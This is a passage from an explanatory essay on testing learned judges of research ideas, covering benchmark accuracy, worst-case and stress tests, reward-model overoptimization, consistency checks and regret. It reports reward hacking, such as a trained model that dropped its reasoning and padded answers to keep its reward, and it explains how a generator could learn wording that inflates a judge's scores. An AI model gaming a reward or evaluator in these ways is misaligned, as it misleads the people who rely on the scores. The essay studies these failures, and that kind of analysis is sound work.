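| Gap of about 1 standard deviation | 494 | 70.9% | 61.9% |
| Gap of about 2 | 284 | 85.6% | 61.3% |
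| Gap of about 3 | 91 | 84.6% | 56.0% |
| All NLP pairs | 869 | 77.1% | 61.1% |
| Other fields | 705 | 45.7% | 46.0% |

The small model leads by 16 percentage points on all the NLP pairs, by 9 on those with the smallest gap and by 29 on those with the largest. It has no lead in other fields. The change of field may not be the only reason, because the test set for other fields also had newer papers, pairs that were not filtered by gap, and descriptions written by a different model.

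Mule and colleagues also tested their models on 1,750 pairs from Wen and colleagues. The best model scored 67.5%, which they compare with 51.4% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 is a fairer comparison, and it scored 77% on the 1,585 pairs that Wen and colleagues report. The small model learned something that carries over to another team's pairs, but it does not match a larger model trained for them.

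### Agreement with a research community

An idea can win on a benchmark and still be too unimportant to pursue. *IdeaTaste* uses a broader standard, the problems and methods that a research community went on to choose. Six language models wrote over 90,000 proposals based on the literature of four areas of AI research as it stood at the end of 2025. *IdeaTaste* then compared the proposals with the papers people published between January and August 2026.

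Citation matching measures how closely the proposals' reference lists resemble those of the 2026 papers. For idea matching, a language model summarizes each proposal and paper in five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. The score is the share of the 2026 papers' parts that at least one similar proposal also contains, with extra weight for parts that rarely match. The 2026 papers don't often match each other either, so the researchers score them against one another to set a "human level", which is between 10% and 14% for ideas. The models reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas.

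The models' proposals shared problems with the human papers much more often than they shared approaches. Even when two of the models wrote as many proposals as there were human papers, up to 17 times the usual number, matching rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level.

Agreement of this kind is different from success. A weak paper counts as much as a strong one, because both record a choice that somebody made, and a proposal that would have worked counts as a miss if nobody pursued it. *IdeaTaste* acknowledges these limits and also reports ratings from 11 reviewers, who scored 192 proposals and papers without being told which were which. The table compares two of the models. The matching figures are for research on automating science, with agents that knew only the definition of the area. The ratings cover all four areas and use a scale from 0 to 100.

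| Source | Idea matching | Overall rating | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 papers | 10.5% | 49.5 | 70.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8% | 22.5 | 35.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.7% | 46.9 | 61.7 |

Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models, but reviewers gave it the lowest ratings. A developer who chose by number of matches would pick Scout over a model whose proposals reviewers thought much more likely to work.

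Across all six models, reviewers rated proposals that matched no human paper as less likely to succeed (46.6) than those that matched one (54.2). *IdeaTaste* concludes that the unmatched proposals are mostly weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. That is plausible, but nobody carried the proposals out. The reviewers also correctly identified 86% of the proposals as coming from a model, which may have affected their ratings.

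*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) also measures agreement, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. They agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time, while Anthropic's model Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the model's figure has a margin of error of about ten points. A commenter on the *TASTE* forum post estimates that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and objects that neither they nor the model had the resources to form a considered opinion.

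### What the choice of cases can flatter

All of these scores are averages over cases that somebody chose. If *q*ᵢ is the share of pair *i* in the test and *y*ᵢ is its correct answer, the accuracy of a judge *J* is

$$\text{Accuracy}(J) = \sum_i q_i \Pr[J(i) = y_i]$$

This has the same form as a win rate, with pairs in place of opponents. *IdeaTaste* averages over papers instead of pairs, and its pool of papers depends on the 20 to 22 landmark papers its researchers picked by hand in each area to start the search.

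The mix of cases can reverse a ranking here too. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. With the standard prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B recognized 100% of the sound proposals but only 5.4% of the unsound ones, so it approved almost everything. With an "aggressive" prompt, it recognized 74.4% of the sound proposals and 55.6% of the unsound ones. The table shows the overall accuracy these rates would give for three different mixes of sound and unsound proposals.

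| Pool | Standard prompt | Aggressive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 80% sound proposals | 81% | 71% |
| Half sound, half unsound | 53% | 65% |
| 80% unsound proposals | 24% | 59% |

A test built from accepted conference papers would probably resemble the first row and favour the model that approves almost everything. Sorting hundreds of machine-written ideas may be closer to the last row.

Pairs from published papers have a similar problem. A paper that introduces a method usually reports that the method won, and many failed ideas are never published. A judge can therefore do well on these pairs without being good at spotting failures, which is why the small test on unpublished ideas is so important.

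Test designers also tend to leave out close calls. Tong and colleagues used pairs in which one paper had significantly more citations. Mule and colleagues kept pairs with a gap of roughly one, two or three standard deviations, so no pair has a gap below 0.8. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments in which the researchers reported strong confidence. These filters make the correct answers more reliable but remove many of the decisions researchers would find hardest.

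A judge is supposed to predict the future, so it should be tested on ideas that came later than the ones it was trained on. Mule and colleagues split the ideas on each leaderboard between training and testing without regard to date. No idea appears in both sets, but the model could still learn from later entries which kinds of method had won on that leaderboard. The date-based tests by Wen and colleagues and Tong and colleagues are better evidence of foresight.

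### Nature does not play against the researcher

A best-response test would replace these averages with a search for the judge's worst case. In a game, the test requires an opponent who gains what the program loses, payoffs that researchers can compute, a fixed strategy they can query, and a set of replies they can search.

Research has no opponent that gains when the judge is wrong, and whether a training method improves a model does not depend on which method the judge preferred. People who cite papers have their own interests, but those rarely include defeating a particular judge.

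Suppose someone ignored this and scored a judge by its worst case over every possible set of results. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the judge picks the first idea in pair *i*, out of *n* pairs. The worst result for that pair is a win for whichever idea the judge is less likely to pick, so the worst-case accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(p_i,\, 1-p_i) \le \frac{1}{2}$$

A judge that tosses a coin for every pair scores 1/2, the best possible result, while one that always commits to an answer scores zero. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 would therefore tie with a judge that reversed each of its answers, even though GPT-4.1 is right on 77% of real pairs and the reversed judge would be right on at most 23%.

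The coin toss wins for the same reason as the uniform mix in rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can exploit any preference. But the purpose of research judgment is to prefer some ideas over others. If we score a judge by the worst case over all possible worlds, everything the judge knows becomes a weakness, because each thing known is false in some possible world.

### Worst cases over plausible worlds

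A more sensible test would consider only worlds that fit the available evidence. Suppose a judge chooses between a simple and a complex method in each of 100 pairs, and nobody is sure which kind wins more often. The table gives invented scores for four judges in three worlds. The last judge studies the evidence for each pair instead of following a rule.

| Judge | Simple methods win 70 pairs | Each kind wins 50 | Complex methods win 70 | Worst case |
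|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the simple method | 70 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Always picks the complex method | 30 | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Studies the evidence | 65 | 62 | 58 | 58 |

The worst-case score is now useful because it puts the judge who studies the evidence in first place and gives low scores to the two rules that do well only if the world suits them. An average over the three worlds would also put that judge first, but it would not separate the other three, which all average 50.

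However, the answer depends on which worlds are on the list. If someone adds a world in which the published evidence is misleading and the last judge gets only 42 pairs right, the coin toss ranks first again. The same issue arises with Davis and colleagues' responders, which choose from a fixed menu. The rules of a game determine the full menu, but in research people have to decide what is plausible, and the judge's developers might leave out worlds they had not thought of, which could be the ones that matter. Measures of regret, which compare a judge with an alternative in the same world, reduce the penalty for worlds where everyone does badly, but they also need a list.

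The list is easier to defend when it consists of observed conditions, such as different fields or years. Tong and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model scored 83.1% on the papers from 2025, but 77.0% on those outside computer science, mathematics and physics. Mule and colleagues' model fell from 77.1% on NLP pairs to 45.7% in other fields. Users learn more from the lower figures about the risk of relying on the judge in a new setting. But these are the worst results among only a few groups, and the judge could do worse in an untested field.

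### The cost of a payoff

The rules of poker determine every payoff, but in research somebody has to run the experiment. Expert researchers spent an average of 103.4 hours carrying out each of the unpublished ideas that Wen and colleagues used. An exploiter's win rate against KataGo was measured over 1,000 games. At 103.4 hours per idea, comparing 1,000 new ideas with existing baselines would take one person about 50 years of full-time work, and training an exploiter would require many more comparisons than that.

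Without running new experiments, a tester can search published results for groups of pairs that a judge gets wrong. But this search covers only ideas that people have already tried and reported. It also needs a minimum group size, because a judge that gets even one pair wrong scores zero on a group containing only that pair. The lowest score among many groups needs checking on new cases, just as the highest score among many exploiters does.

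The recorded answers can also be wrong. Wen and colleagues used a language model to extract results from papers and then had students check its work. The students found errors in 11% of the examples in the first round of cross-checking and in 2.5% in the fourth. A search for a judge's mistakes would tend to pick out such errors, because a correct judgment counts as a mistake when the recorded answer is wrong.

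Calculating exploitability also requires the game value. The closest counterpart for research is the accuracy of the best possible judge, which is unknown. Two short descriptions may not contain enough information to determine which idea will win, in which case even the best possible judge would get some pairs wrong. A judge with 77% accuracy could be 23 points below the best possible score or already close to it. The human level in *IdeaTaste* and the 77% agreement among researchers in *TASTE* are useful reference points, but they don't establish the highest achievable accuracy.

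### Querying a model and querying a person

A trained language model meets the requirement for a fixed strategy well. Once its developers stop changing it, a tester can give it the same pair thousands of times, in any order and wording, without earlier attempts affecting later answers. If the judge also searches the literature, as Wen and colleagues' system does, the tester has to freeze the collection of papers too, since new search results could change the judge's answers.

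People are much harder to test this way. Wen and colleagues' 25 experts made 225 predictions in total, and the researchers discarded three because the expert had already read both ideas. An expert who sees the same pair again in different words will probably recognize it. Experts also learn from what they read, and the researchers in *TASTE* could change their scores after talking to colleagues. A search that needs thousands of answers from one unchanging judge can therefore work on a model, but it would hardly work on the people these studies compare the model with.

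### Tests of order, wording and length

The last requirement is a set of replies to search. The rules of Go define every legal move, but there is no list of all possible research ideas. A tester can still easily explore part of the space by rewriting an idea without changing its content. The correct answer stays the same, so she does not need another experiment. Several of the stress tests in these studies work this way.

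The order-swapping rule is a very small best-response test because it scores the model, for each pair, on whichever order is worse for it. A model that always picks the first idea would average about 50% if the order were random, but it scores 0 under this rule. Before training, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 5.3% on Tong and colleagues' test, below the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each order. Mule and colleagues report that their trained models gave the same answer in both orders for more than 85% of pairs.

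Wen and colleagues tried to mislead their system by adding the names of ten famous laboratories, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the descriptions of losing ideas, but its accuracy barely changed. Mule and colleagues had another language model paraphrase the winning idea in each pair, and their trained models did about as well as before. In *TIGER* (2026), a method for generating ideas that suit a particular researcher, a separate model rewrites each idea in neutral language before the judge scores it, so that persuasive phrasing alone doesn't raise the score.

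Other tests sort the existing pairs instead of changing them. For example, the researchers look for a preference for long descriptions by comparing accuracy on pairs where the longer idea won with accuracy on pairs where it lost. Wen and colleagues found a slight preference for longer ideas and no clear preference for newer ones. Most of Mule and colleagues' models favoured newer ideas on the pairs with the widest gaps. One of these models sometimes explained its choice by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. That model scored highest of all their models on the pairs from Wen and colleagues. Mule and colleagues suggest that the preference reflects an uneven set of pairs and point out that newer ideas are often stronger.

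To find shortcuts that people might not think of, Wen and colleagues used a language model in three steps:

1. Show it five pairs at a time and ask how the ideas that the system preferred differ from the ones it rejected. Repeating this 500 times gave 500 possible shortcuts, such as a preference for more mathematical ideas.
2. Check each shortcut against the whole test set, and keep those that would give the right answer for between 25% and 75% of pairs. This left 289.
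3. Compare the system's accuracy on pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer with its accuracy on the rest.

On average, the system scored 81.3% on pairs where a shortcut gave the right answer and 68.5% on pairs where it gave the wrong one. The system does not simply follow any one of these shortcuts, since it would then get every pair in the second group wrong. But it probably relies partly on some of them. For 34 of the 289 shortcuts, accuracy on the second group fell below 62%, and these included preferring more complex ideas and preferring ideas specialized for one task. Wen and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the system relies on irrelevant features.

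This last test comes closest to an exploiter, because it starts from the system's own choices. But it examines one feature at a time and averages over at least a quarter of the test set, so it could miss a combination of features that misleads the system on a small group of pairs. If one wording in a hundred would change the system's answer, a rewording test with a single paraphrase will miss it 99% of the time, while an exploiter could keep trying until it found that wording.

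Mule and colleagues saw how persistent such a search can be when they trained models. They rewarded one model for correct answers and for marking off a section of reasoning. Partway through training, it stopped writing reasoning but still received the reward for the format. When they added a penalty for short responses, it repeated the same three or four sentences before answering. Nature does not adapt to exploit a judge's weak points, but someone whose funding depends on the judge's approval has a reason to search for them, and a model trained to write ideas that the judge scores highly would do so automatically.

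## Three tests that search for the failures of a learned judge

One way to look for a judge's failures is to train a model against it, rewarding the model for each research idea that the judge scores highly. Such a model is the closest thing research has to an exploiter. A tester can also bet against the judge's probabilities, or compare the judge's past choices with the ones that turned out best.

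### Optimizing ideas against the judge

Suppose a judge scores every idea, and a developer trains a generator (a model that writes ideas) to earn the highest score it can. The reward is the score rather than the idea's true value, so the generator's best response is whichever idea scores highest. That idea may well be good, but the judge overrates some ideas and underrates others, and a search for the highest score favours the overrated ones.

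The damage is the value that the user gives up by following the judge. For a set *A* of available ideas, let *v*(*i*) be the value of idea *i* and *s*(*i*) its score. The judge's loss is

$$L(A) = \max_{i \in A} v(i) - v(i^*), \qquad i^* = \arg\max_{i \in A} s(i)$$

A judge that ranks the best idea first has zero loss, just as an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability. The first term in the loss is what a perfect judge would have obtained, so it corresponds to the game value. Unlike a game value, it changes with the set of ideas.

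A simple model shows how the loss behaves. Let each score equal the idea's value plus noise, where value and noise are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The judge then picks the better of two random ideas 75% of the time, close to the 77% that Wen and colleagues report for published ideas. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for the expected value of an idea with a given score. With a mean of zero it is

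$$E[v \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(v)}{\text{Var}(v) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})} = \frac{s}{2}$$

Half of a high score is therefore value and half is noise. The table gives the averages for sets of different sizes.

| Number of ideas | Top score | Value of the top-scoring idea | Value of the best idea | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
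| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 | 1.13 |

The judge is useful in every row. With 100 ideas, the one it picks is worth 1.77, more than about 96% of all ideas. Its choice improves with a longer list, but a perfect judge's choice would improve more, so the loss grows. A user who trusted the scores would also expect twice the value she gets. Halving every score would correct her expectation but wouldn't change which idea ranks first.

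The same model gives the expected loss for other accuracies. If a judge ranks a fraction *a* of random pairs correctly, the correlation between score and value is ρ = sin(π(*a* − ½)), and the expected loss is (1 − ρ) times the expected value of the best idea.

| Accuracy on pairs | Loss with 100 ideas | Loss with 10,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 63.6% | 1.47 | 2.26 |
| 75% | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| 77% | 0.63 | 0.96 |
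| 90% | 0.12 | 0.19 |

The first row uses Wen and colleagues' result on unpublished ideas. They present this result as a sign that their system could serve as a reward model (a model whose scores are the reward in training) for idea generators. In the simple model used here, a judge with that accuracy loses more than half of the best idea's value. The conversion is rough, because real ideas and errors need not follow normal distributions, and because the order-swapping rule makes the measured accuracy a stricter measure than the model's.

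### When the generator controls the noise

So far, the model has treated the noise as random. Suppose instead that the generator learns to write descriptions that set the noise to 6, regardless of the idea's value. An idea with a value of −2, worse than about 98% of ideas, then scores 4, which is higher than the 3.55 that the best-scoring of 100 ordinary ideas usually gets. If the judge picks it over those 100, the loss is 2.51 + 2 = 4.51, about six times the earlier loss.

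The judge's accuracy on the original pairs is still 75%, because none of those ideas has the feature the generator learned to add. A developer who checked only that figure would see no change. In the same way, a developer who checked only KataGo's win rate would have missed its trouble with rings.

A generator with this ability can still produce good ideas, since an idea's value still adds to its score. But training reinforces whatever raises the score most easily, and it is probably easier to improve the description than the idea.

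### Measured over-optimization

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as a model optimizes a learned reward. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and they trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized answers against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

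With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For the second method, known as best-of-*n*, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would write. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and falls to zero at *d* = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with *n* up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with *n* up to 60,000.

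Independent noise in the proxy's score cannot explain the fall, because true value would then still rise with the score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimization produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, and the proxy's scores for such answers no longer track quality. They did not expect their models to be capable of actively manipulating a proxy, and they warn against extrapolating to models that are. Their models were from the GPT-3 family, and current models are far more capable.

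Their results are also somewhat reassuring, because larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. They found weak evidence that proxies with the same error on ordinary test data hold up equally well under optimization. If so, a developer can learn something about robustness from ordinary accuracy, at least against an optimizer of this kind.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a larger version of the experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* to measure how much additional training data helps. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and labeled up to 300,000 pairs of answers. Proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters learned from these labels, then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. A proxy's highest gold score grew roughly in line with √log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons it learned from. Going from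 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log *M* by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, log *M* fits almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but returns diminish quickly under both formulas.

They derived this formula from a model much like the worked example, in which a policy picks from independent normal values after seeing noisy comparisons. They prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

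$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the true values, *K* is the permitted KL divergence and *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound rises with more optimization until *K* reaches about log(*pM*). After that, the data are the limit, and further optimization only adds a risk of choosing worse answers. Doubling the data limit takes roughly the fourth power of the effective number of comparisons, for example a trillion instead of a thousand.

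The proof assumes that comparisons give no information about answers that were not compared. A trained judge can generalize, so the bound does not predict how judges of research will perform. Both studies also treated another model's judgments as the truth and tested general answers instead of research ideas.

### Generators trained on judges of research

Several groups now train idea generators on the scores of a learned judge. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026), three other language models, GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, evaluated the ideas against earlier research weighted by citations. All three ranked the trained generator above both its baseline and a version fine-tuned on examples. Using different models for the evaluation is sensible, because a weakness specific to the reward model would not raise the scores they give. But all three evaluators come from OpenAI and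 may share weaknesses, much as several Go programs misjudged the same rings. Their agreement also doesn't show how the ideas would turn out in practice.

*Debate as Reward* (2026) reports "numerous forms of reward hacking", in which the generator raised its reward without writing better ideas. The researchers tried more than fifty prompts for the judge and measured its improvement on 177 cases labeled by experts. The cases came from several training runs, so unlike ordinary test pairs, they include ideas from generators trained to score well. But a fixed set contains only the kinds of failure that earlier generators produced, so a judge that passes it could still fail against a new generator, as the repaired KataGo did against new exploiters.

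*TIGER* adds a second judge to the one that has learned a researcher's taste. The second judge checks each idea for faithfulness to the request, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence, and weaknesses reduce the reward. An idea that only one judge overrates therefore gets a lower reward. However, the generator trains against both judges, so it could still find ideas that both overrate. *EvoIdeator* (2026) uses a single language model, but has it assess each item on a checklist separately so that good writing can't hide poor feasibility.

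HARPA, a hypothesis-generation system by Vasu and others, provides a result closer to true value. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), HARPA's reward model learned from the outcomes of earlier experiments. When an automated research system tried to test the hypotheses, 20 runs succeeded, compared with 11 for a baseline. This suggests optimizing against a judge can bring real gains, as the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curve predicts. But a successful run shows that an experiment was feasible, and the hypothesis may still have been wrong or unimportant.

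Each of these comparisons is between a trained generator and a weaker one. To measure the judge's loss, researchers would also need to know the value of the ideas it ranked lower.

### The cost of finding true losses

Training a generator against a learned judge only partly meets the requirements of a full best-response test. The judge is a fixed strategy if the developer freezes it, as *TIGER* does. The tester can search a large set of replies, though never every possible idea. The generator is only partly an opponent, because it gains from a high score whether the idea is good or bad. The main obstacle is measuring the payoffs, because finding each idea's true value requires an experiment.

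Running 20 ideas would take one person about a year at the pace of the researchers who carried out Wen and colleagues' unpublished ideas. But the tester can learn something without running them all. If she runs the top-ranked idea and a few others, and one of the others has a higher true value, the loss for the full set is at least the difference between the two. Luck in the experiments can inflate this difference, so she should repeat the experiments for both ideas.

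The test is much better at finding ideas that the judge overrates than ideas it underrates. If the judge gives low scores to a whole productive line of research, the generator learns not to propose it. The best idea in the set is then worth less than it could have been, so the measured loss may be small even though the judge has steered the generator away from the best work. A small loss is also little evidence that the judge is reliable if the generator was too weak to find its mistakes.

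### Betting against stated probabilities

A judge that states probabilities can contradict itself, and a tester can detect this without running any experiments. Suppose ties are impossible, and a judge gives idea A a 60% chance of beating idea B but, when asked separately, gives B a 60% chance of beating A. Treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if that idea wins, and require the judge to buy or sell at its own prices. A bettor can then sell the judge one ticket of each kind for a total of $1.20. She has to pay $1 on exactly one of them, so she makes 20 cents whichever idea wins.

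Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The order-swapping rule from the idea-prediction studies catches the extreme case, in which a judge picks whichever option comes first.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee across all logically possible outcomes. She trades with an automated market maker that adjusts its price as she buys or sells. If she moves the price of an event from *p* to *p*′, she earns log(*p*′/*p*) when the event happens and log((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)) when it doesn't.

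In the example, her best choice is to move both prices from 0.6 to 0.5. She loses log(0.6/0.5) ≈ 0.182 on the idea that wins and gains log(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.223 on the one that loses, for a sure profit of about 0.041. For any claim with probability *p* whose opposite has probability *q*, the profit is

$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right)$$

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.01 on this measure, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that differs from 1 by 0.1, but they score 0.057 because the measure penalizes errors near certainty more heavily.

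They tested eight language models, with various prompts, on ten kinds of logical relationship. The questions came from prediction platforms and news articles. Their answers were already known, so the researchers could also calculate each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better. The table gives the failure rates of OpenAI's o1-mini on four of the checks, along with the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score across forecasters. In each pair, the first figure is for platform questions and the second is for news questions.

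| Check | What should hold | o1-mini failures | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | The same probability for a reworded question | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Both events | P(A and B) within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |

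The conditional check would apply naturally to research. If a judge gives a new method a 50% chance of working, and a follow-up an 80% chance if the method works, it should give a 40% chance that both work. This check was also the best predictor of accuracy on the platform questions. On the news questions, forecasters that were more consistent on the negation check tended to be slightly less accurate. Paleka and colleagues add that part of the overall correlation between consistency and accuracy arises because stronger models are better at both, and that they tested only a limited selection of forecasters.

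### Consistent forecasts can still be wrong

If inconsistency caused inaccuracy, removing it should improve the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o mini related questions and replacing its answers with the prices the bettor would have chosen. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

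A forecaster with no knowledge can pass the negation and paraphrase checks by answering 50% to every question. A judge could also rank every idea in exactly the wrong order and still give consistent probabilities for every comparison, because a reversed ranking contains no contradictions.

The judge in the worked example would pass too. It could treat each idea's value as normally distributed around half its score and calculate all its probabilities from those distributions. Those probabilities would be consistent with each other, so the bettor could not guarantee a profit. Yet the judge would lose an average of 0.73 with 100 ordinary ideas, and far more once a generator controlled the noise.

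Betting formally meets all four requirements of a best-response test. The bettor gains exactly what the judge loses, logic determines her guaranteed profit, the judge can be frozen, and each check gives her a set of trades to search. But the game tests consistency, so a judge can play it perfectly without knowing which ideas work. The test needs only more questions and a way to check that they are logically related. Paleka and colleagues generated 3,000 checks from 900 questions about events up to 2028, so a tester can use the checks years before the outcomes are known.

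Their checks come from a fixed list of rules, which a judge could learn to satisfy. They suggest training an adversary to write the checks that a forecaster is most likely to fail. This adversary would be an exploiter in the usual sense, but it would still find only contradictions.

### Traders who learn from outcomes

A bettor can also profit from consistent errors if she sees enough outcomes. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies this for mathematical statements.

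1. Each day, a reasoner publishes a price between 0 and $1 for each statement in a formal language. The price represents the probability that the statement is true.
2. A separate process slowly proves theorems and adds them to a public list.
3. A trader sees all the prices so far and places orders. She has more time to think each day, but her computing time can grow only polynomially with the number of days.
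4. The trader's shares are valued in every possible world that the theorems on the list have not yet ruled out. A share is worth $1 in worlds where its statement is true and nothing in the others.

A trader exploits the reasoner if her possible net worth never falls below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader with limited computing time can exploit it.

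For example, if the reasoner forever prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader can buy a share every day. After the proof appears, each share is certain to earn her 50 cents, so her profit grows without limit. She can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose at least one of two statements must be true, and she buys ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents. She pays $5 for shares that are worth at least $10.

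The criterion is looser than a ban on Dutch books because the reasoner's prices may be inconsistent for a while, as long as no trader can make unlimited profit from the inconsistency. It is also stricter, because the reasoner has to learn patterns that traders could otherwise bet on. For instance, if the digits of π are hard to predict, the reasoner's price for "the *n*th digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents for large *n*.

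Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this criterion. The algorithm combines more and more possible traders into one large trader and, each day, looks for prices at which that trader has no worthwhile trades. Such prices exist because the traders' orders have to change smoothly with the prices, so a trader who buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between.

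For research, experimental results would have to take the place of proofs. A frozen judge would do badly in that setting, because if it makes a systematic error that a simple rule can detect, a trader can bet on that error for as long as results keep arriving. Only a judge that keeps learning can avoid this, so the test is better suited to a forecaster that updates with each new result than to a finished model.

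The guarantee is weak in practice. It rules out unlimited profits but allows any finite number of mistakes, so a laboratory limited to a hundred experiments could make the wrong choice every time without violating the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical because it uses computing power inefficiently and has poor bounds on how soon its good properties appear. The traders also need outcomes to learn from, and research produces outcomes only for ideas that somebody tries.

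### Regret in hindsight

Regret is the difference between what a decision-maker's choices earned and what the best alternative would have earned. In each of *T* rounds, let a judge choose one idea from a list, and let *v*ₜ(*J*) be the value of its choice in round *t*. Compare it with a set *H* of simple rules, such as "always choose the cheapest idea". The judge's regret is

$$R_T = \max_{h \in H} \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t(h) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t(J)$$

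In the invented example of 100 choices between simple and complex methods, the judge who studied the evidence was right 65 times when simple methods won 70. Always picking the simple method would have been right 70 times, so the judge's regret was 5. When complex methods won 70, the same judge was right 58 times, for a regret of 12. When each kind won 50, the judge was right 62 times and either fixed rule would have been right 50 times, for a regret of −12. Regret can be calculated from the world that actually happened, without the list of plausible worlds that a worst case requires.

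In games, regret is closely tied to exploitability. The running totals that give counterfactual regret minimization its name are regrets for single actions. Suppose two programs train against each other for *T* rounds of a two-player zero-sum game, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are their regrets compared with the best single strategy for each seat. Then their average strategies satisfy

$$\text{NashConv} = \frac{R_1 + R_2}{T}$$

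If both players' regret per round approaches zero, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. This works because each player has faced an opponent that was also learning. A judge that picks from ordinary lists of ideas has no such opponent, so its low regret in the past doesn't limit how much a generator could exploit it later.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

A stricter version of regret compares each choice with the best idea on that round's list, which makes it the loss *L*(*A*) added up over many lists. But which idea turns out best depends partly on luck. Suppose each idea's result is the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable one, both with standard normal distributions. Out of 100 ideas, the most promising one will have an average result of 2.51. The best result among the 100 will average 3.55, because luck usually lifts one of the other ideas above the most promising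 one. Even the best possible judge therefore has an average regret of 1.04 per list. Comparing the judge with fixed rules avoids most of this problem, since a fixed rule's luck averages out over many lists.

The greater difficulty is that a laboratory trying one idea from a list of ten never learns how the other nine would have done. Published comparisons avoid this only because somebody ran both ideas. For example, Wen and colleagues' test for shortcuts gives a partial measure of regret. Their system had no regret compared with the shortcuts they kept, because it was right more often than any of them, but they had excluded every shortcut that was about as accurate as the system or more accurate.

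A laboratory could estimate regret by choosing some ideas at random. Suppose it makes 1,000 choices from lists of ten and picks at random in 100 of them. Any rule would have made the same choice in about 10 of those 100 cases, and the average result in those cases is an unbiased estimate of how well the rule does. But ten results give only a rough estimate, and the 100 random projects would take one person about five years. The method can't measure regret compared with the best idea on each list, because the laboratory would have to run the whole list to find out which idea was best.

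Regret fully meets only one of the four requirements, a set of replies to search, since a tester can try every rule in *H*. Measuring regret takes no opponent, and the judge doesn't have to stay fixed or answer repeated questions, because a record of past decisions is enough. Researchers can therefore score people as well as models. Payoffs are again the problem, because the record contains results only for the ideas that somebody chose.

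Measuring regret would also miss any failure that has not yet come up. Before researchers found the ring attack, Go players who followed KataGo's advice in ordinary games would have had little reason to regret it.
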